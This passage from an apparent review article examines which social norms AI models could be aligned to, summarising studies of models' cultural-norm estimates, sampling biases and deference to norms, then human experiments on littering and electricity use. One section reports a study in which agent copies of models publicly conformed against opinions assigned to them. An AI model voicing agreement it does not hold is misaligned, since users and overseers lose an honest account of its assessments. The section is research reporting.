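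They examined the size of the differences between societies separately from their pattern. Suppose the survey averages for answering the boss at night in three countries are −1, 0 and 1. A model that estimates −0.4, 0 and 0.4 gets the pattern right, but its differences are only 0.4 times as large as in the survey. If it instead estimated 0, 1 and −1, its estimates would vary by the right amount but have a correlation of −0.5 with the survey averages.

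| Model | Size of differences between societies (survey = 1) | Correlation across societies | Correlation across scenarios within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

All four models have successors. Eriksson and colleagues used some of these, including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, to review drafts of the paper, but didn't test those models.

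The last column shows why this result doesn't contradict the American one. Within a society, the models ranked scenarios well from least to most appropriate. But talking at a party is more acceptable than shouting on a bus almost everywhere, so a model that gave the world average for every scenario, whichever country the prompt named, would also rank them fairly well. A benchmark that scores one country at a time can therefore give a high score to a model that captures little of how countries differ. The similarity scores that developers use for survey answers have the same weakness when countries mostly agree.

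The models exaggerated the difference between polite and rude behavior but understated the differences between societies. They weren't simply avoiding extreme numbers, since within a society they spread their ratings of different scenarios 1.33 to 1.58 times as widely as people did. Sampling error in the survey explains little of why the estimated differences between societies were too small. After a correction for it, they were still only 47% to 54% of the measured size. The correlations across societies, corrected for noise in both the survey and the models' answers, were between 0.26 and 0.40.

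Accuracy depended heavily on the behavior. GPT-5's correlation across societies averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.12 for using a mobile phone and 0.07 for talking. All four models did better on behaviors that people would object to as vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences in such behavior, but they treat this as provisional because the study covered only 15 behaviors. If they are right, models may predict norms about kissing in public more accurately than norms about ignoring the boss at night.

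The researchers also tried to get better answers by changing the prompts. Prompting in the local language, which they tested for 16 societies and 30 scenarios, raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12 and removed 22% to 69% of the shortfall in size. But when they prompted four models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each country's language, the extra variation matched the real differences better than English prompts did in only two of the models. None of the models recovered the differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. Asking directly how appropriate a behavior is in a society, instead of what its people would say on average, didn't solve the problem either.

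When the prompt named no society, three of the models gave ratings closest to the ones they gave for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings were closest to the ones it gave for Australia, with the United States second. But when the ratings given without a named society were compared with the survey data, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th closest of the 90 societies, depending on the model.

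The models were also poor at estimating how norms have changed. An earlier survey, from 2000 to 2003, covered 120 of the same scenarios in 26 societies. The researchers asked the models to estimate ratings for now and for twenty years ago. Guessing that every behavior had become more acceptable would have given the right direction for 56% of those that changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the direction right for 65%, and the other models for 46% to 52%. A developer therefore can't count on a model to update an old survey.

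The survey is an imperfect benchmark because it used convenience samples, on average 70% students, and some averages rest on very few ratings. Still, the averages for students alone were almost identical to those for everyone, and telling GPT-5 to predict the ratings of university students barely improved its accuracy. On belief in God, the samples' averages correlated at 0.85 with those from nationally representative surveys. Better samples might raise the weak correlations somewhat, but sampling is unlikely to explain why the models made societies look so alike. Eriksson and colleagues can't tell whether the models lack the knowledge or the prompts fail to bring it out.

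### Predicting what people think of one another

A model that should follow perceived norms has to know what people believe about others, including their mistakes. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, tested this with the 125-country survey in which people greatly underestimated how many others would give 1% of their income to fight global warming. They asked four models to predict the average guess in each country. (The guesses concern willingness to pay, not a norm as such.)

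Given only a country's name, most models were off by less than 10 percentage points. The researchers then also gave the models the share of people in the country who had said they were willing to pay.

| Model | Average error with the country's name only | Average error with actual willingness added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 points | 5.4 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 points | 5.4 points |
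| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 points | 13.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 points | 14.9 points |

The added figure helped two models and misled the other two. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash relied on it too much and overestimated how accurate people's guesses were. When given everything the researchers supplied, including income, education and temperature, these models predicted an average gap between actual and perceived willingness of about 15 and 14 points, while the real gap was nearly 29. In effect, they partly replaced what people believe about others with what people say about themselves. A developer who gives a model approval figures and then asks about perceived norms could get the same kind of error.

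Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted an average gap of 27 points, and its predictions of each country's gap correlated with the real gaps at 0.77. That correlation is inflated because both gaps are calculated from the same figure for actual willingness. If 80% of people in country A are willing and the average guess is 48%, while in country B the figures are 60% and 40%, the gaps are 32 and 20 points. A model that guessed 44% for both countries would predict gaps of 36 and 16 points, correctly giving A the larger gap without knowing anything about what people in either country believe.

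The average error, about 5 points, is better evidence. Two regression models were trained on some countries' results and tested on others, with errors of 4.7 and 4.8 points. Claude did about as well on the test countries, with an error of 4.6 points, without seeing the training results in its prompt.

Powdthavee and Geiger tested whether the models worked out their answers from the information in the prompt or reproduced memorized ones. Actual willingness was the main country characteristic associated with high guesses in both the survey and the models' predictions. They also removed pieces of information from the prompt one at a time. Removing actual willingness raised the error by 1.5 points for Claude and 2.2 for Llama. Attaching the wrong country's name to the data made almost no difference, which suggests that the models weren't just reproducing a memorized figure for the named country.

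In a further test, Powdthavee and Geiger changed the figure in the prompt to 15% for countries where more than half of people were willing to pay, and to 75% for the others. A model that relied mainly on this figure should have made much larger errors. But the error rose by only 5.3 points for GPT-4o mini and 1.6 for Llama, and Claude's increase of 0.8 could have been due to chance. The researchers conclude that the best models combine the information flexibly. At least for Claude, though, the test doesn't show what the predictions depended on.

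Some of the models' accuracy may also come from having memorized the survey results, which came out in early 2024, before the reported training cutoffs of three of the four models. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the most recent training data, made the worst predictions. All four models are now old, and all were less accurate for poorer countries and those with less internet access. Their accuracy also varied by subject. On 24 gaps in how Americans perceive support for climate policies, the average error was 3.7 points for Llama, 8.3 for Claude and 17 for GPT-4o mini.

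### Mixing the usual with the ideal

Predicting an average is different from answering as a typical person would. In *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025), Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues argue that when a model picks one value out of many, its choice reflects both what is statistically normal and what it treats as ideal. If so, a model meant to represent actual practice may give answers somewhere between practice and an ideal.

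Their design uses three questions, which they put to the model in separate conversations. One asks for the average, such as how many hours of TV a person watches in a day. Another asks for the ideal number of hours. The third asks for the first number that comes to mind, and the answer is the sample. The researchers then calculate how far the sample has moved from the average toward the ideal:

lean = (average − sample) / (average − ideal)

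A lean of 0 means the sample equals the average, and a lean of 1 means it equals the ideal. In one run, GPT-4 gave an average of 3.5 hours of TV, an ideal of 2 and a sample of 2.5, which is a lean of 0.67.

The latest version of the study, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), covers 500 concepts and 15 models. According to its summary, samples consistently moved toward the ideal, and the effect was stronger in larger models and in those with instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. In a medical example, GPT-4 tended to recommend recovery times shorter than the average it had given. Prompts meant to correct the bias did not fully remove it.

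The first version, *Exploring Value Biases* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024), shows why the design needs care. GPT-4's samples were on the ideal side of the average in 24 of 36 categories, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. But some samples made no sense. For calories eaten in a day, the average was 2,400, the ideal 2,000 and the sample 3.7, which gives a lean of about 6. For hours of sleep in a night, the sample was 3.2.

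Of the 36 samples, 32 were between 2 and 6, whether the question was about minutes, dollars or percentages. The ideal was zero in 19 categories, including parking tickets and lies told in a week. A model that tends to output "3" when prompted to be spontaneous will therefore often seem to lean toward an ideal of zero. This makes the count of 24 weak evidence. The larger study is more convincing only to the extent that its samples were plausible numbers.

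A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers invented a hobby called glubbing and gave the model 100 people's weekly hours, drawn from a distribution with a mean of 45. One version of the prompt said that glubbing was healthy and gave higher grades for more hours, while another gave higher grades for fewer hours. The model reported the average accurately in both versions, but the number it picked shifted toward the hours with better grades. Since the hours came from the same distribution each time, a tendency to pick a particular number can't explain the shift.

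Suppose the average employee in the night-messages country answers six late messages a week, and a model treats zero as ideal. The model might correctly give six when asked for the average, but four when asked to play a typical employee and report how many he answered last week. A developer who simulated a thousand employees this way would underestimate actual practice. The result wouldn't measure the country's personal approval either, because the ideal is the model's own, and Sivaprasad and colleagues report that models' ideals often differ from people's.

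### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

Distribution matching requires a model to reproduce disagreement as well as the average. Some researchers attempt this through silicon sampling, in which a model answers as many different people. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested the method mainly on GPT-4o. When they told it to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%, it chose A all 200 times. When they reversed the probabilities, it switched to B. But when they asked for the whole distribution in one answer, it gave 70% and 30%.

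The model picked some numbers more often than others even when all should have been equally likely. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls, and when told not to pick 42, it returned 37 in 52% of them. This bias may also help explain GPT-4's many samples near 3.

Jang and colleagues measured errors by the total variation distance between the model's distribution P and the target Q:

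TV(P, Q) = ½ Σₖ |P(k) − Q(k)|

Total variation distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the target is 70% A and 30% B, choosing A every time gives a distance of ½ (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.30. Across five targets, eight kinds of prompt that asked for one choice at a time had average distances of 0.43 or more, even with instructions to reason step by step. Two that asked the model to describe the distribution had distances of 0.03. Raising the temperature, the usual setting for making answers more random, wouldn't have solved the problem. On some targets the model gave such a high probability to its first choice that a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, and the maximum is 2.

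The same failure appeared with real survey questions. The researchers had GPT-4o answer 100 Pew questions as each of 100 imagined Americans, described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The average distance from the real answers was 0.46. It fell to 0.22 when they instead asked the model once per question how Americans as a whole would answer. When they repeated some of the questions 50 times, the model gave the same answer every time for 57% of the pairs of imagined respondent and question.

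A description with six characteristics fits many Americans who disagree with one another. If the model gives every middle-aged Democratic woman with a degree the same opinion about late-night messages, it removes the disagreement among such women. This consistency would not be a fault if each description stood for one actual person, since people often give the same answer when asked again. In the night-messages country, where 30% approve, a thousand simulated adults might all say that staff shouldn't have to reply. The simulation would then get the majority answer right, but its distance from the true distribution would be 0.30.

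Instruction tuning, which makes a model useful as an assistant, seems to make it worse at matching a target. In three families of small open models, the average distance from five artificial targets rose after tuning from 0.19 to 0.34, from 0.20 to 0.45 and from 0.20 to 0.54. In another family, OLMo-2, it rose at each stage of tuning. Qwen2.5-Coder, which had a great deal of extra training on other text, did about as well as the model it started from. Instruction tuning may therefore make models worse at simulating a population, although the original models weren't reliable either.

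GPT-4o and the small models are well behind current ones, but the results suggest practical remedies that don't depend on the model. A developer who needs the distribution can ask for it directly. One who needs separate answers from simulated people can vary the wording and the order of the options between calls, a change that reduced the error on the Pew questions by 21%. An assistant that can run code could also write out the distribution and have a program sample from it at random. The simulated answers would then vary as much as the described distribution, but would repeat any mistake in it. If the model has little information about a country's norms, those mistakes could be large.

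## How the choice changes what a model says

Changing the alignment target can reverse an assistant's advice in the night-messages country. Suppose an employee asks whether to answer the boss at 10 p.m., and the assistant must say either "reply" or "wait". The simplest rule is to give the majority answer, "reply" if the target figure is above 50% and "wait" if it is below. A developer could also have the model sample its answer, with the target figure as the probability of "reply".

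| Target | Figure | Majority answer | Users out of 100 told to reply, if the model samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal approval | 30% | Wait | 30 |
| Actual practice | 45% | Wait | 45 |
| Perceived approval | 65% | Reply | 65 |
| Perceived practice | 80% | Reply | 80 |

Under the majority rule, the advice here depends on whether the developer measured people's own views and conduct or their beliefs about one another. Approval and actual practice lead to the same advice even though they are 15 points apart. The 45% figure is also close to the 50% cutoff. If it came from a random sample of 400 staff, the margin of error would be about 5 points, so another sample could change the advice.

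Switching targets reverses the majority answer only if 50% lies between the actual share and the average guess. That was true in the global climate survey, where actual willingness to pay was 69% and the average guess was 43%, but it may not be true within a single country. Powdthavee and Geiger list gaps of 12 points in Thailand and 44 in Guinea. A 12-point underestimate changes the answer only if actual willingness is between 50% and 62%, while a 44-point underestimate changes it anywhere between 50% and 94%.

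When a model samples its answers, moving from personal to perceived approval raises the number of users told to reply from 30 to 65 in 100, instead of reversing the advice. Sampling suits a simulated poll, but it is an odd way to give advice. With a 30% target, two colleagues who ask the same question will get opposite answers 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). Sampling also makes the effect of the target hard to see. If a researcher asks two models once each, one aimed at personal approval and the other at perceived approval, their answers will differ 56% of the time, which is not much more than the 42% for two answers from the personal-approval model.

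Sampling from perceived approval is also difficult because the 65% is an average of respondents' guesses. To imitate individual respondents, a model would instead need the share who think that most people approve.

A model told to sample may still give the majority answer, as GPT-4o did when asked for a 70/30 split. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found that larger and more advanced models, including Gemini 3.0 Pro, also fail to sample reliably from simple distributions. Jang and colleagues suggest that training methods contribute, because a model rewarded for one answer at a time does best by repeating a single answer. Suppose a developer rewards the model whenever it agrees with a randomly chosen adult in the night-messages country. Always saying "wait" earns the reward 70% of the time, while sampling at 70/30 earns it 58% (0.7² + 0.3²). Jang and colleagues propose scoring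 groups of answers together instead.

The assistant could also report the gap by saying, "About 30% of adults here approve of late replies, although people guess that 65% do." The user would then hear both figures whichever target the model follows, but the figures have to be right. If a model underestimated this gap by the same proportion as GPT-4o mini did in the climate study, it would put perceived approval at about 49% and miss that people wrongly believe a majority approves of late replies.

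### A norm against a preference

*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) tests whether models favor a cultural norm or a person's preference when the two conflict. The norms in its benchmark, PACT, come from CultureAtlas and the etiquette stories in NormAd. For each norm, GPT-4o wrote a plausible preference that conflicts with it. For example, guests in India are expected to wait for the host before eating, but one guest would like to start while the food is hot.

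Every scenario has an actor, who must decide what to do, and a receiver, whose country supplies the norm. The actor comes from the same country, a nearby one or a distant one. Varying both people's age and gender as well gives 48 versions of each of 6,640 scenarios, or 318,720 in all. Four annotators checked a sample of 200 and found 96% of them usable. (Borah and colleagues report removing other items that a model had flagged, but the published total is exactly 48 times the number of source scenarios, which leaves no room for removals.)

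The prompt states the norm and what the actor and the receiver each prefer. In one arrangement, the actor wants to depart from the norm and the receiver wants to keep it. In another, the reverse is true. In the last, both would rather ignore it. The model then decides whether the actor should follow the norm or the preference for departing from it.

The stated norm is close to perceived approval, but a preference is only what a person would like, which may differ from what they approve of. The hungry guest may want to eat and still think that waiting for the host is a good rule. So this is not quite a comparison between perceived and personal approval.

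Borah and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, along with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. All six are well behind the best current models. The table shows how often each model's answer followed the preference.

| Model | CultureAtlas scenarios | NormAd scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.2% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| DeepSeek 7B Chat | 23.8% | 2.1% |
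| Qwen3 4B | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3.2% | 20.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0.6% |

Llama set norms aside most often, and Mistral almost never did. The ranking of the models between them depends on the source of the scenarios. The rates are less reliable than the ranking, since Llama allowed the preference 74% to 78% of the time in another of the paper's analyses.

On NormAd scenarios, Llama allowed the actor to ignore a norm 35% of the time when only the actor wanted to and 75% of the time when both people did. But in a separate test, larger models allowed it an average of 26% of the time when both people wanted to. An assistant like that could tell an employee to reply at 10 p.m. when she and her boss would both rather she waited until morning. Following the norm isn't always a mistake in such cases, because some norms, such as giving up a seat on a bus, protect other people.

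The strength of the preference made almost no difference. Models allowed preferences based on serious concerns, such as health or privacy, 23.5% of the time, and those based on minor conveniences 24.4% of the time. A good adviser would presumably treat a dietary restriction differently from a wish to save time. A keyword method sorted the preferences, so some may be in the wrong group.

Models also deferred to norms more in some countries than in others. Llama allowed preferences most often in Australia, Brazil, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, and least often in Bangladesh, South Sudan, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Saudi Arabia. The scenarios differ between countries, so part of this gap may reflect which norms the datasets contain. If the rest comes from the models, users in Bangladesh would be told to follow the custom more often than users in Australia with similar wishes. Changing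 a person's age or gender moved the results by only about one percentage point.

Larger versions of the open models differed from the small ones by less than 5 points. Instruction tuning made Llama much more willing to allow preferences and Qwen slightly more so, but it pushed DeepSeek, OLMo and especially Mistral toward following norms. Borah and colleagues note that Meta describes training Llama on human preferences for helpfulness and safety, which might favor a user's wishes, but they don't claim to have shown that this caused Llama's shift.

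A developer can therefore change how much a model defers to norms without choosing an alignment target. Anyone who trains a model on a cultural survey should test it before and after, or they may attribute to the survey a tendency the model already had. A simple instruction is unlikely to correct the tendency. Telling models to balance norms and preferences changed the rate by about one point for most of them and by 8 points for DeepSeek.

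### The same two questions for people and models

Borah and colleagues also recruited 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each read seven scenarios from a pool of 63 and chose between the norm and the preference twice. According to the study's project page, the two questions were "What would you personally do if you were the actor?" and "What would most people in this situation consider appropriate?"

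The question about most people measures perceived approval. The other question measures what respondents think they would do themselves, which can differ from what they approve of. Someone might take off her shoes at a host's door while thinking the rule is silly. The answers therefore can't show the gap between personal and perceived approval, although they do distinguish respondents' views of themselves from their views of most people. The table gives the share who chose the preference over the norm.

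| Participants' country | For themselves | As what most people consider appropriate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42.1% | 30.0% | +12.1 |
| India | 23.9% | 18.6% | +5.3 |
| United Kingdom | 23.9% | 21.8% | +2.1 |
| United States | 22.9% | 26.8% | −3.9 |
| South Africa | 33.9% | 41.1% | −7.2 |

Brazilians said they would depart from norms more often than others would consider appropriate, while South Africans said they would do so less often. If participants were spread evenly, there were only 40 per country, so the British and American gaps could easily be due to chance. The simple average of the five gaps is only 1.7 points because larger gaps in opposite directions partly cancel out, as they do for women's support for affirmative action.

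One Brazilian scenario shows the same reversal as the night-messages scenario. A host offers coffee to a guest who would rather avoid caffeine late in the day. Only 20% of the Brazilians who judged it would accept the coffee, but 80% said that most people would consider it appropriate to accept. A model that gave the majority answer would tell the guest to decline if it targeted what people say they would do, and to accept if it targeted perceived approval. The percentages probably come from about five people, so they illustrate the problem but are too limited to support conclusions about Brazil.

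People were also more likely to say they would follow the norm in scenarios from distant countries (79%) than in scenarios from their own (66%). An assistant that learned from visitors might therefore overstate how closely residents follow their own customs.

The models answered the same two questions. The table's persona column shows the gap when the model was prompted to answer as someone from a participant's country and demographic group.

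| Model | Preference, for itself | Preference, as what most people consider appropriate | Gap | Gap with persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 42.6% | 8.5% | +34.1 | +34.0 |
| OLMo | 64.8% | 43.2% | +21.6 | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek | 38.6% | 17.6% | +21.0 | +30.9 |
| Llama | 24.4% | 9.7% | +14.7 | +5.4 |
| Qwen | 11.4% | 3.4% | +8.0 | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 13.6% | 9.7% | +3.9 | +16.3 |
| Average | 32.6% | 15.3% | +17.2 | +18.4 |

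The models' average gap is 17 to 18 points, about ten times the human gap. Most of the difference comes from the question about other people. Averaged over the five countries, participants chose the preference for themselves 29% of the time, close to the models' 33%. But they chose it as the generally appropriate option 28% of the time, compared with 15% for the models. The models made society look stricter than the participants thought it was, so a developer who used them to estimate perceived approval would exaggerate the pressure to conform.

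The wording of the question can affect the answer more than the choice of model. Mistral favored the preference less than 1% of the time when asked what the actor should do, but 43% of the time when asked what it would do as the actor. The two tests also used different scenarios and labeled the options differently, so the wording doesn't account for the whole gap. Still, the two results make it hard to call Mistral simply "norm-following".

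Even the order of the options had large effects. In a separate check of the question about personal choice, OLMo followed the norm 42% of the time when that option came first and 88% when it came second. That difference is twice OLMo's gap between the two questions, so the figures for individual models are less reliable than the overall pattern.

The researchers also examined whether models were divided on the scenarios that divided people. They ran each model as 20 personas per scenario and compared agreement among the personas with agreement among participants. At a shared meal in Nepal, for instance, half the participants would wait for the host to serve them and half would serve themselves, so the personas should have disagreed too. The highest correlation was only 0.24, for GPT-5.4-mini, so the model's disagreement accounts for about 6% of the variation in human disagreement.

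The study's design partly explains this weak match. Scenarios averaged about 22 participants each, too few to measure disagreement precisely, and the models ran at a temperature of zero, so their answers could vary only when the persona changed. Still, users can't rely on a model with such a weak match to warn them when people disagree about a norm.

### Agents with assigned opinions

In PACT, a model makes a single decision. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) looks at what models say in a group when their assigned opinion conflicts with an apparent norm. In each of 100 scenarios, 20 copies of a model discussed a policy, such as returning to the office five days a week. YS gave reasons to oppose the policy to 16 of the copies and reasons to support it to the other 4.

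The agents first stated their opinions privately. Eight randomly chosen agents then spoke in each of two rounds of discussion. Next, YS inserted a message from someone who admitted to serious concerns and asked whether anyone else felt the same way. Two more rounds followed, with ten speakers in each. A program classified the statements by keywords, such as "harmful" for opposition and "makes sense" for support.

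| Model | Opponents who conformed in public | Same, without the instructions to conform | Discussions in which opposition then rose by over 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 53% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79% | 89% | 15% |
| Qwen3 235B | 82% | 69% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 66% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 70% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 84% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 52% | 9% |
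| Kimi K2.7 | 94% | 92% | 0% |

Conformity averaged 90% in workplace scenarios, and it was about as high when a few peers favored a policy as when a chief executive had ordered it. Suppose a developer simulated a staff meeting about replying to messages at night, with 20 agents, and set 14 of them to disapprove, as most staff do. If 90% of those 14 conformed, only one or two agents would object. A developer who took the discussion as evidence of what staff personally approve of would conclude that over 90% of them accept replying at night.

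YS assigned the agents their opinions, instructed opponents to fit in, and described other people as supportive. The results therefore don't show that models have private opinions they conceal.

The measure also counted neutral remarks as conformity, which matters because many of the assigned objections were mild. In one scenario, opponents of a ban on gas leaf blowers consider the goal understandable but the timeline too short. An agent that said this would be expressing its assigned view, but the program might well score the remark as neutral. Human raters who checked GPT-4o mini's discussions found more conformity than the program did (70% against 58%). This suggests that the keywords didn't inflate that model's figure, but it doesn't settle whether neutral remarks should count as conformity.

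YS's best evidence is a test that removed two instructions from the prompts, the goal of fitting in and the description of others as supportive. In that test, 52% to 92% of opponents still conformed, so those two instructions can't explain all the conformity. But the standard prompts also named the people who had endorsed the policy and told the supporting agents to voice their support, and the test left those parts in. DeepSeek conformed more without the two instructions than with them, which is also puzzling.

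Whether this amounts to pluralistic ignorance depends on what the agents believed about one another. After the discussion, YS asked three of the models to estimate how many in the group privately opposed the policy. The true figure was 80%. GPT-4o's average estimate was 49%, and 58% of its agents put opposition below half, which fits pluralistic ignorance. GPT-4o mini's average was 66%, and only 15% of its agents put opposition below half. Most of them apparently knew they were in the majority and often conformed anyway, which is closer to preference falsification. For Kimi, the reported average is 42%, but only 0.1% of its agents are reported to have estimated less than half, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

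YS concludes that simulations may make norms look more stable than they are, because one objection can bring down a norm in real societies. But the study did not run the same discussions with human groups, and the best-known cases of sudden change are remembered because the change happened, so they don't show how often one objection succeeds. The models' response also depended on the message. When the objector mentioned having spoken privately with several people who agreed, the share of discussions with a large rise in opposition went from 48% to 64% for GPT-4o and from 9% to 47% for Llama. Announcing an anonymous poll with 80% opposed led to lower shares, 25% for GPT-4o and 36% for Llama.

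A model's answer can follow the apparent norm even when its prompt contains a contrary opinion. Developers who train a model to match personal approval should therefore also test it with prompts that mention what everyone else supports.

### The missing training experiment

No published experiment seems to have trained one copy of a model on what people approve of and another on what they think others do or approve of, and then compared the answers. Existing work covers parts of the question.

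In the closest training study, *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote simple codes for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartments and online comments. Some participants judged only whether certain features were present, such as high sugar content in a photographed meal. Others read the rule against such features and judged whether the meal broke it. Participants found fewer violations when they applied the rule directly, although the two methods should logically identify the same ones. The difference was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and less than 8 for clothing and comments.

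The researchers then trained the same kinds of model on each set of labels. Models trained on the factual labels wrongly reported more violations than models trained on direct judgments. The loss of accuracy was as large as if the researchers had corrupted 20% to 40% of the labels or discarded at least half of the data.

This shows that changing a survey's question can change the decisions of a model trained on the answers. The 35-point gap between personal and perceived approval in the night-messages country is larger than any gap in that study, so it would probably affect a model's decisions too. But all the study's participants gave their own judgments, and its models were small classifiers that don't give advice.

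*Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023) has labels closer to the ones needed. Its annotators marked what offended them and what they thought would offend people with other political views. The study describes these predictions as challenging to teach a model. If that is still true, a model aimed at perceived approval might match its target less accurately than a model aimed at personal approval, and a comparison of the two would have to account for this.

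Other studies change the question in the prompt without retraining the model. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) asked models for a descriptive verdict and a normative verdict on the same scenarios, and recorded whether each verdict treated people equally. Qwen3-32B went from unequal to equal treatment in 21% of scenarios and from equal to unequal in 15%, so 36% of its verdicts changed but the net change was only 6 points. Researchers comparing two targets should therefore count changed answers as well as compare averages. In hiring scenarios, GPT-5.5 always gave an equal verdict when the question was descriptive, but gave an unequal one in 66 of 150 cases when it was normative.

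In *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026), Deng, Li and colleagues gave four models the questions about drinking that Prentice and Miller had put to Princeton students. With no information about the participants, the models scored between 0.79 and 0.98 out of 1 for reproducing the gap between students' own comfort with drinking and the comfort they attributed to others. These scores are less impressive than they sound, because on an 11-point scale a model that found no gap where the real one was 0.78 points, as in Schroeder and Prentice's study, could still score 0.92. The models' training data may also have included accounts of the Princeton experiment.

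Researchers could test how the choice changes a model's answers by asking the same people what they approve of and what they think others approve of, then training one copy of a model on each set of answers. They would also need a second copy trained on personal approval, to show how much answers vary when the training target stays the same. The test should include open-ended requests for advice, norms that weren't in the training data, and norms on which the two sets of answers agree, since the copies should give the same advice on those.

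## What happens when people are told what others do or think

An assistant with many users may change the norm it reports. If it tells a million employees that 80% of staff answer the boss at night, many who used to wait until morning may start replying at night, and a false figure could come closer to being true. A developer choosing an alignment target needs to know how people react to such information, which psychologists and economists have studied since long before chatbots.

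### Litter on the floor

The 1990 paper in which Cialdini and colleagues separated descriptive from injunctive norms also reports five experiments on littering. The first involved 139 people returning to their cars in a hospital parking garage. The researchers had either cleaned the garage or covered the floor with litter, which suggested what other people did there. On the way to the car, each person passed an accomplice of the researchers who either dropped a handbill or walked by. People then found a large handbill under their windshield wiper and, with no trash can nearby, had to take it with them or drop it. The table shows how many people littered.

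| Garage | Accomplice walked by | Accomplice dropped a handbill |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14% | 6% |
| Littered | 32% | 54% |

People littered more in the littered garage, especially after the accomplice had drawn their attention to the floor. If they had simply been copying the accomplice, littering should have risen in the clean garage too. Instead it fell from 14% to 6%, although that drop could be due to chance.

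An experiment with 484 residents of a women's dormitory gave a clearer result. When the floor by the mailboxes was clean, 10.7% dropped a flier there. When the floor was covered in litter, 26.7% did, but only 3.6% did when a single piece of watermelon rind lay on an otherwise clean floor. Cialdini and colleagues think the rind made people notice how clean the rest was. That part of the theory now looks less secure because a 2021 replication by Bergquist and colleagues, according to FORRT's chapter on social norms, observed that even one piece of litter can lead people to drop more. The replication did confirm that the state of a place affects littering.

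Cialdini and colleagues found by accident a way to show people that littering was common but disapproved of. One day the wind blew the garage litter into a neat line against a wall, as if someone had swept it there, and almost nobody littered. The researchers then tested 127 more people with the litter either scattered or swept into piles. Both arrangements showed that people littered there, but the piles also suggested that someone disapproved. When the accomplice dropped a handbill, littering rose from 33% to 45% among people who saw scattered litter and fell from 29% to 18% among those who saw piles. Neither change was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was.

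In the last experiment, a reminder of the rule against littering was enough to reduce it. Of the library visitors who found a handbill on their car asking them not to litter, 10% dropped it, compared with 25% of those whose handbill recommended the local art museum.

Cialdini and colleagues conclude that when what others do conflicts with what others approve of, people follow whichever they are paying attention to. This is an interpretation of people's behavior, since the researchers didn't ask anyone what they had noticed. If it is right, an assistant that reports both kinds of norm can still influence a user by stressing one of them. For example, "Most of your colleagues probably reply, though few people approve" may have a different effect from "Few people approve, though most of your colleagues probably reply."

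### Neighbors' electricity

People who are doing better than average can also slip toward the average when they learn what it is. Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007), in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, left notes on the doors of 290 households in San Marcos, California. Each note gave the household's recent electricity use, the neighborhood average and tips for saving energy. On half of the notes, the researchers also drew a smiling face if the household had used less than average and a frowning one if it had used more. The table shows daily use in kilowatt-hours before and after the first note.

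| Household | Note | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above average | Average only | 21.47 | 20.25 | −1.22 |
| Above average | Average and frown | 20.63 | 18.91 | −1.72 |
| Below average | Average only | 10.38 | 11.27 | +0.89 |
| Below average | Average and smile | 10.34 | 10.58 | +0.24 |

Heavy users cut back, but light users who saw only the average used more. Among light users who also got a smile, the increase was small enough to be due to chance.

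Every household got a note, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without one. Some light users had probably used unusually little that fortnight and would have used more afterwards anyway. Comparing light users who got a smile with those who didn't avoids this problem. The increase was 0.65 kilowatt-hours larger without the smile, which is only about 1.4 times the standard error implied by the published figures. In the three weeks after the second note, the difference was 0.88 kilowatt-hours, or about twice its standard error. The evidence that a sign of approval prevents the increase is decent but not strong.

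The average-only notes saved almost nothing overall, because the 64 heavy users together saved about 78 kilowatt-hours a day and the 79 light users together used about 70 more. Schultz and colleagues think the same effect may explain the mixed results of campaigns against student drinking. By 2002, nearly half of 746 American colleges in one survey had adopted campaigns that told students how little their peers really drank. Some studies found that students then drank less, others found no substantial change, and a few found more drinking or larger misperceptions. Most students overestimate how much others drink, but estimates of the share who underestimate it range from a fifth to nearly half. A poster that reads "four or fewer drinks" for most students at a party may lead someone who doesn't drink to think that three would be normal.

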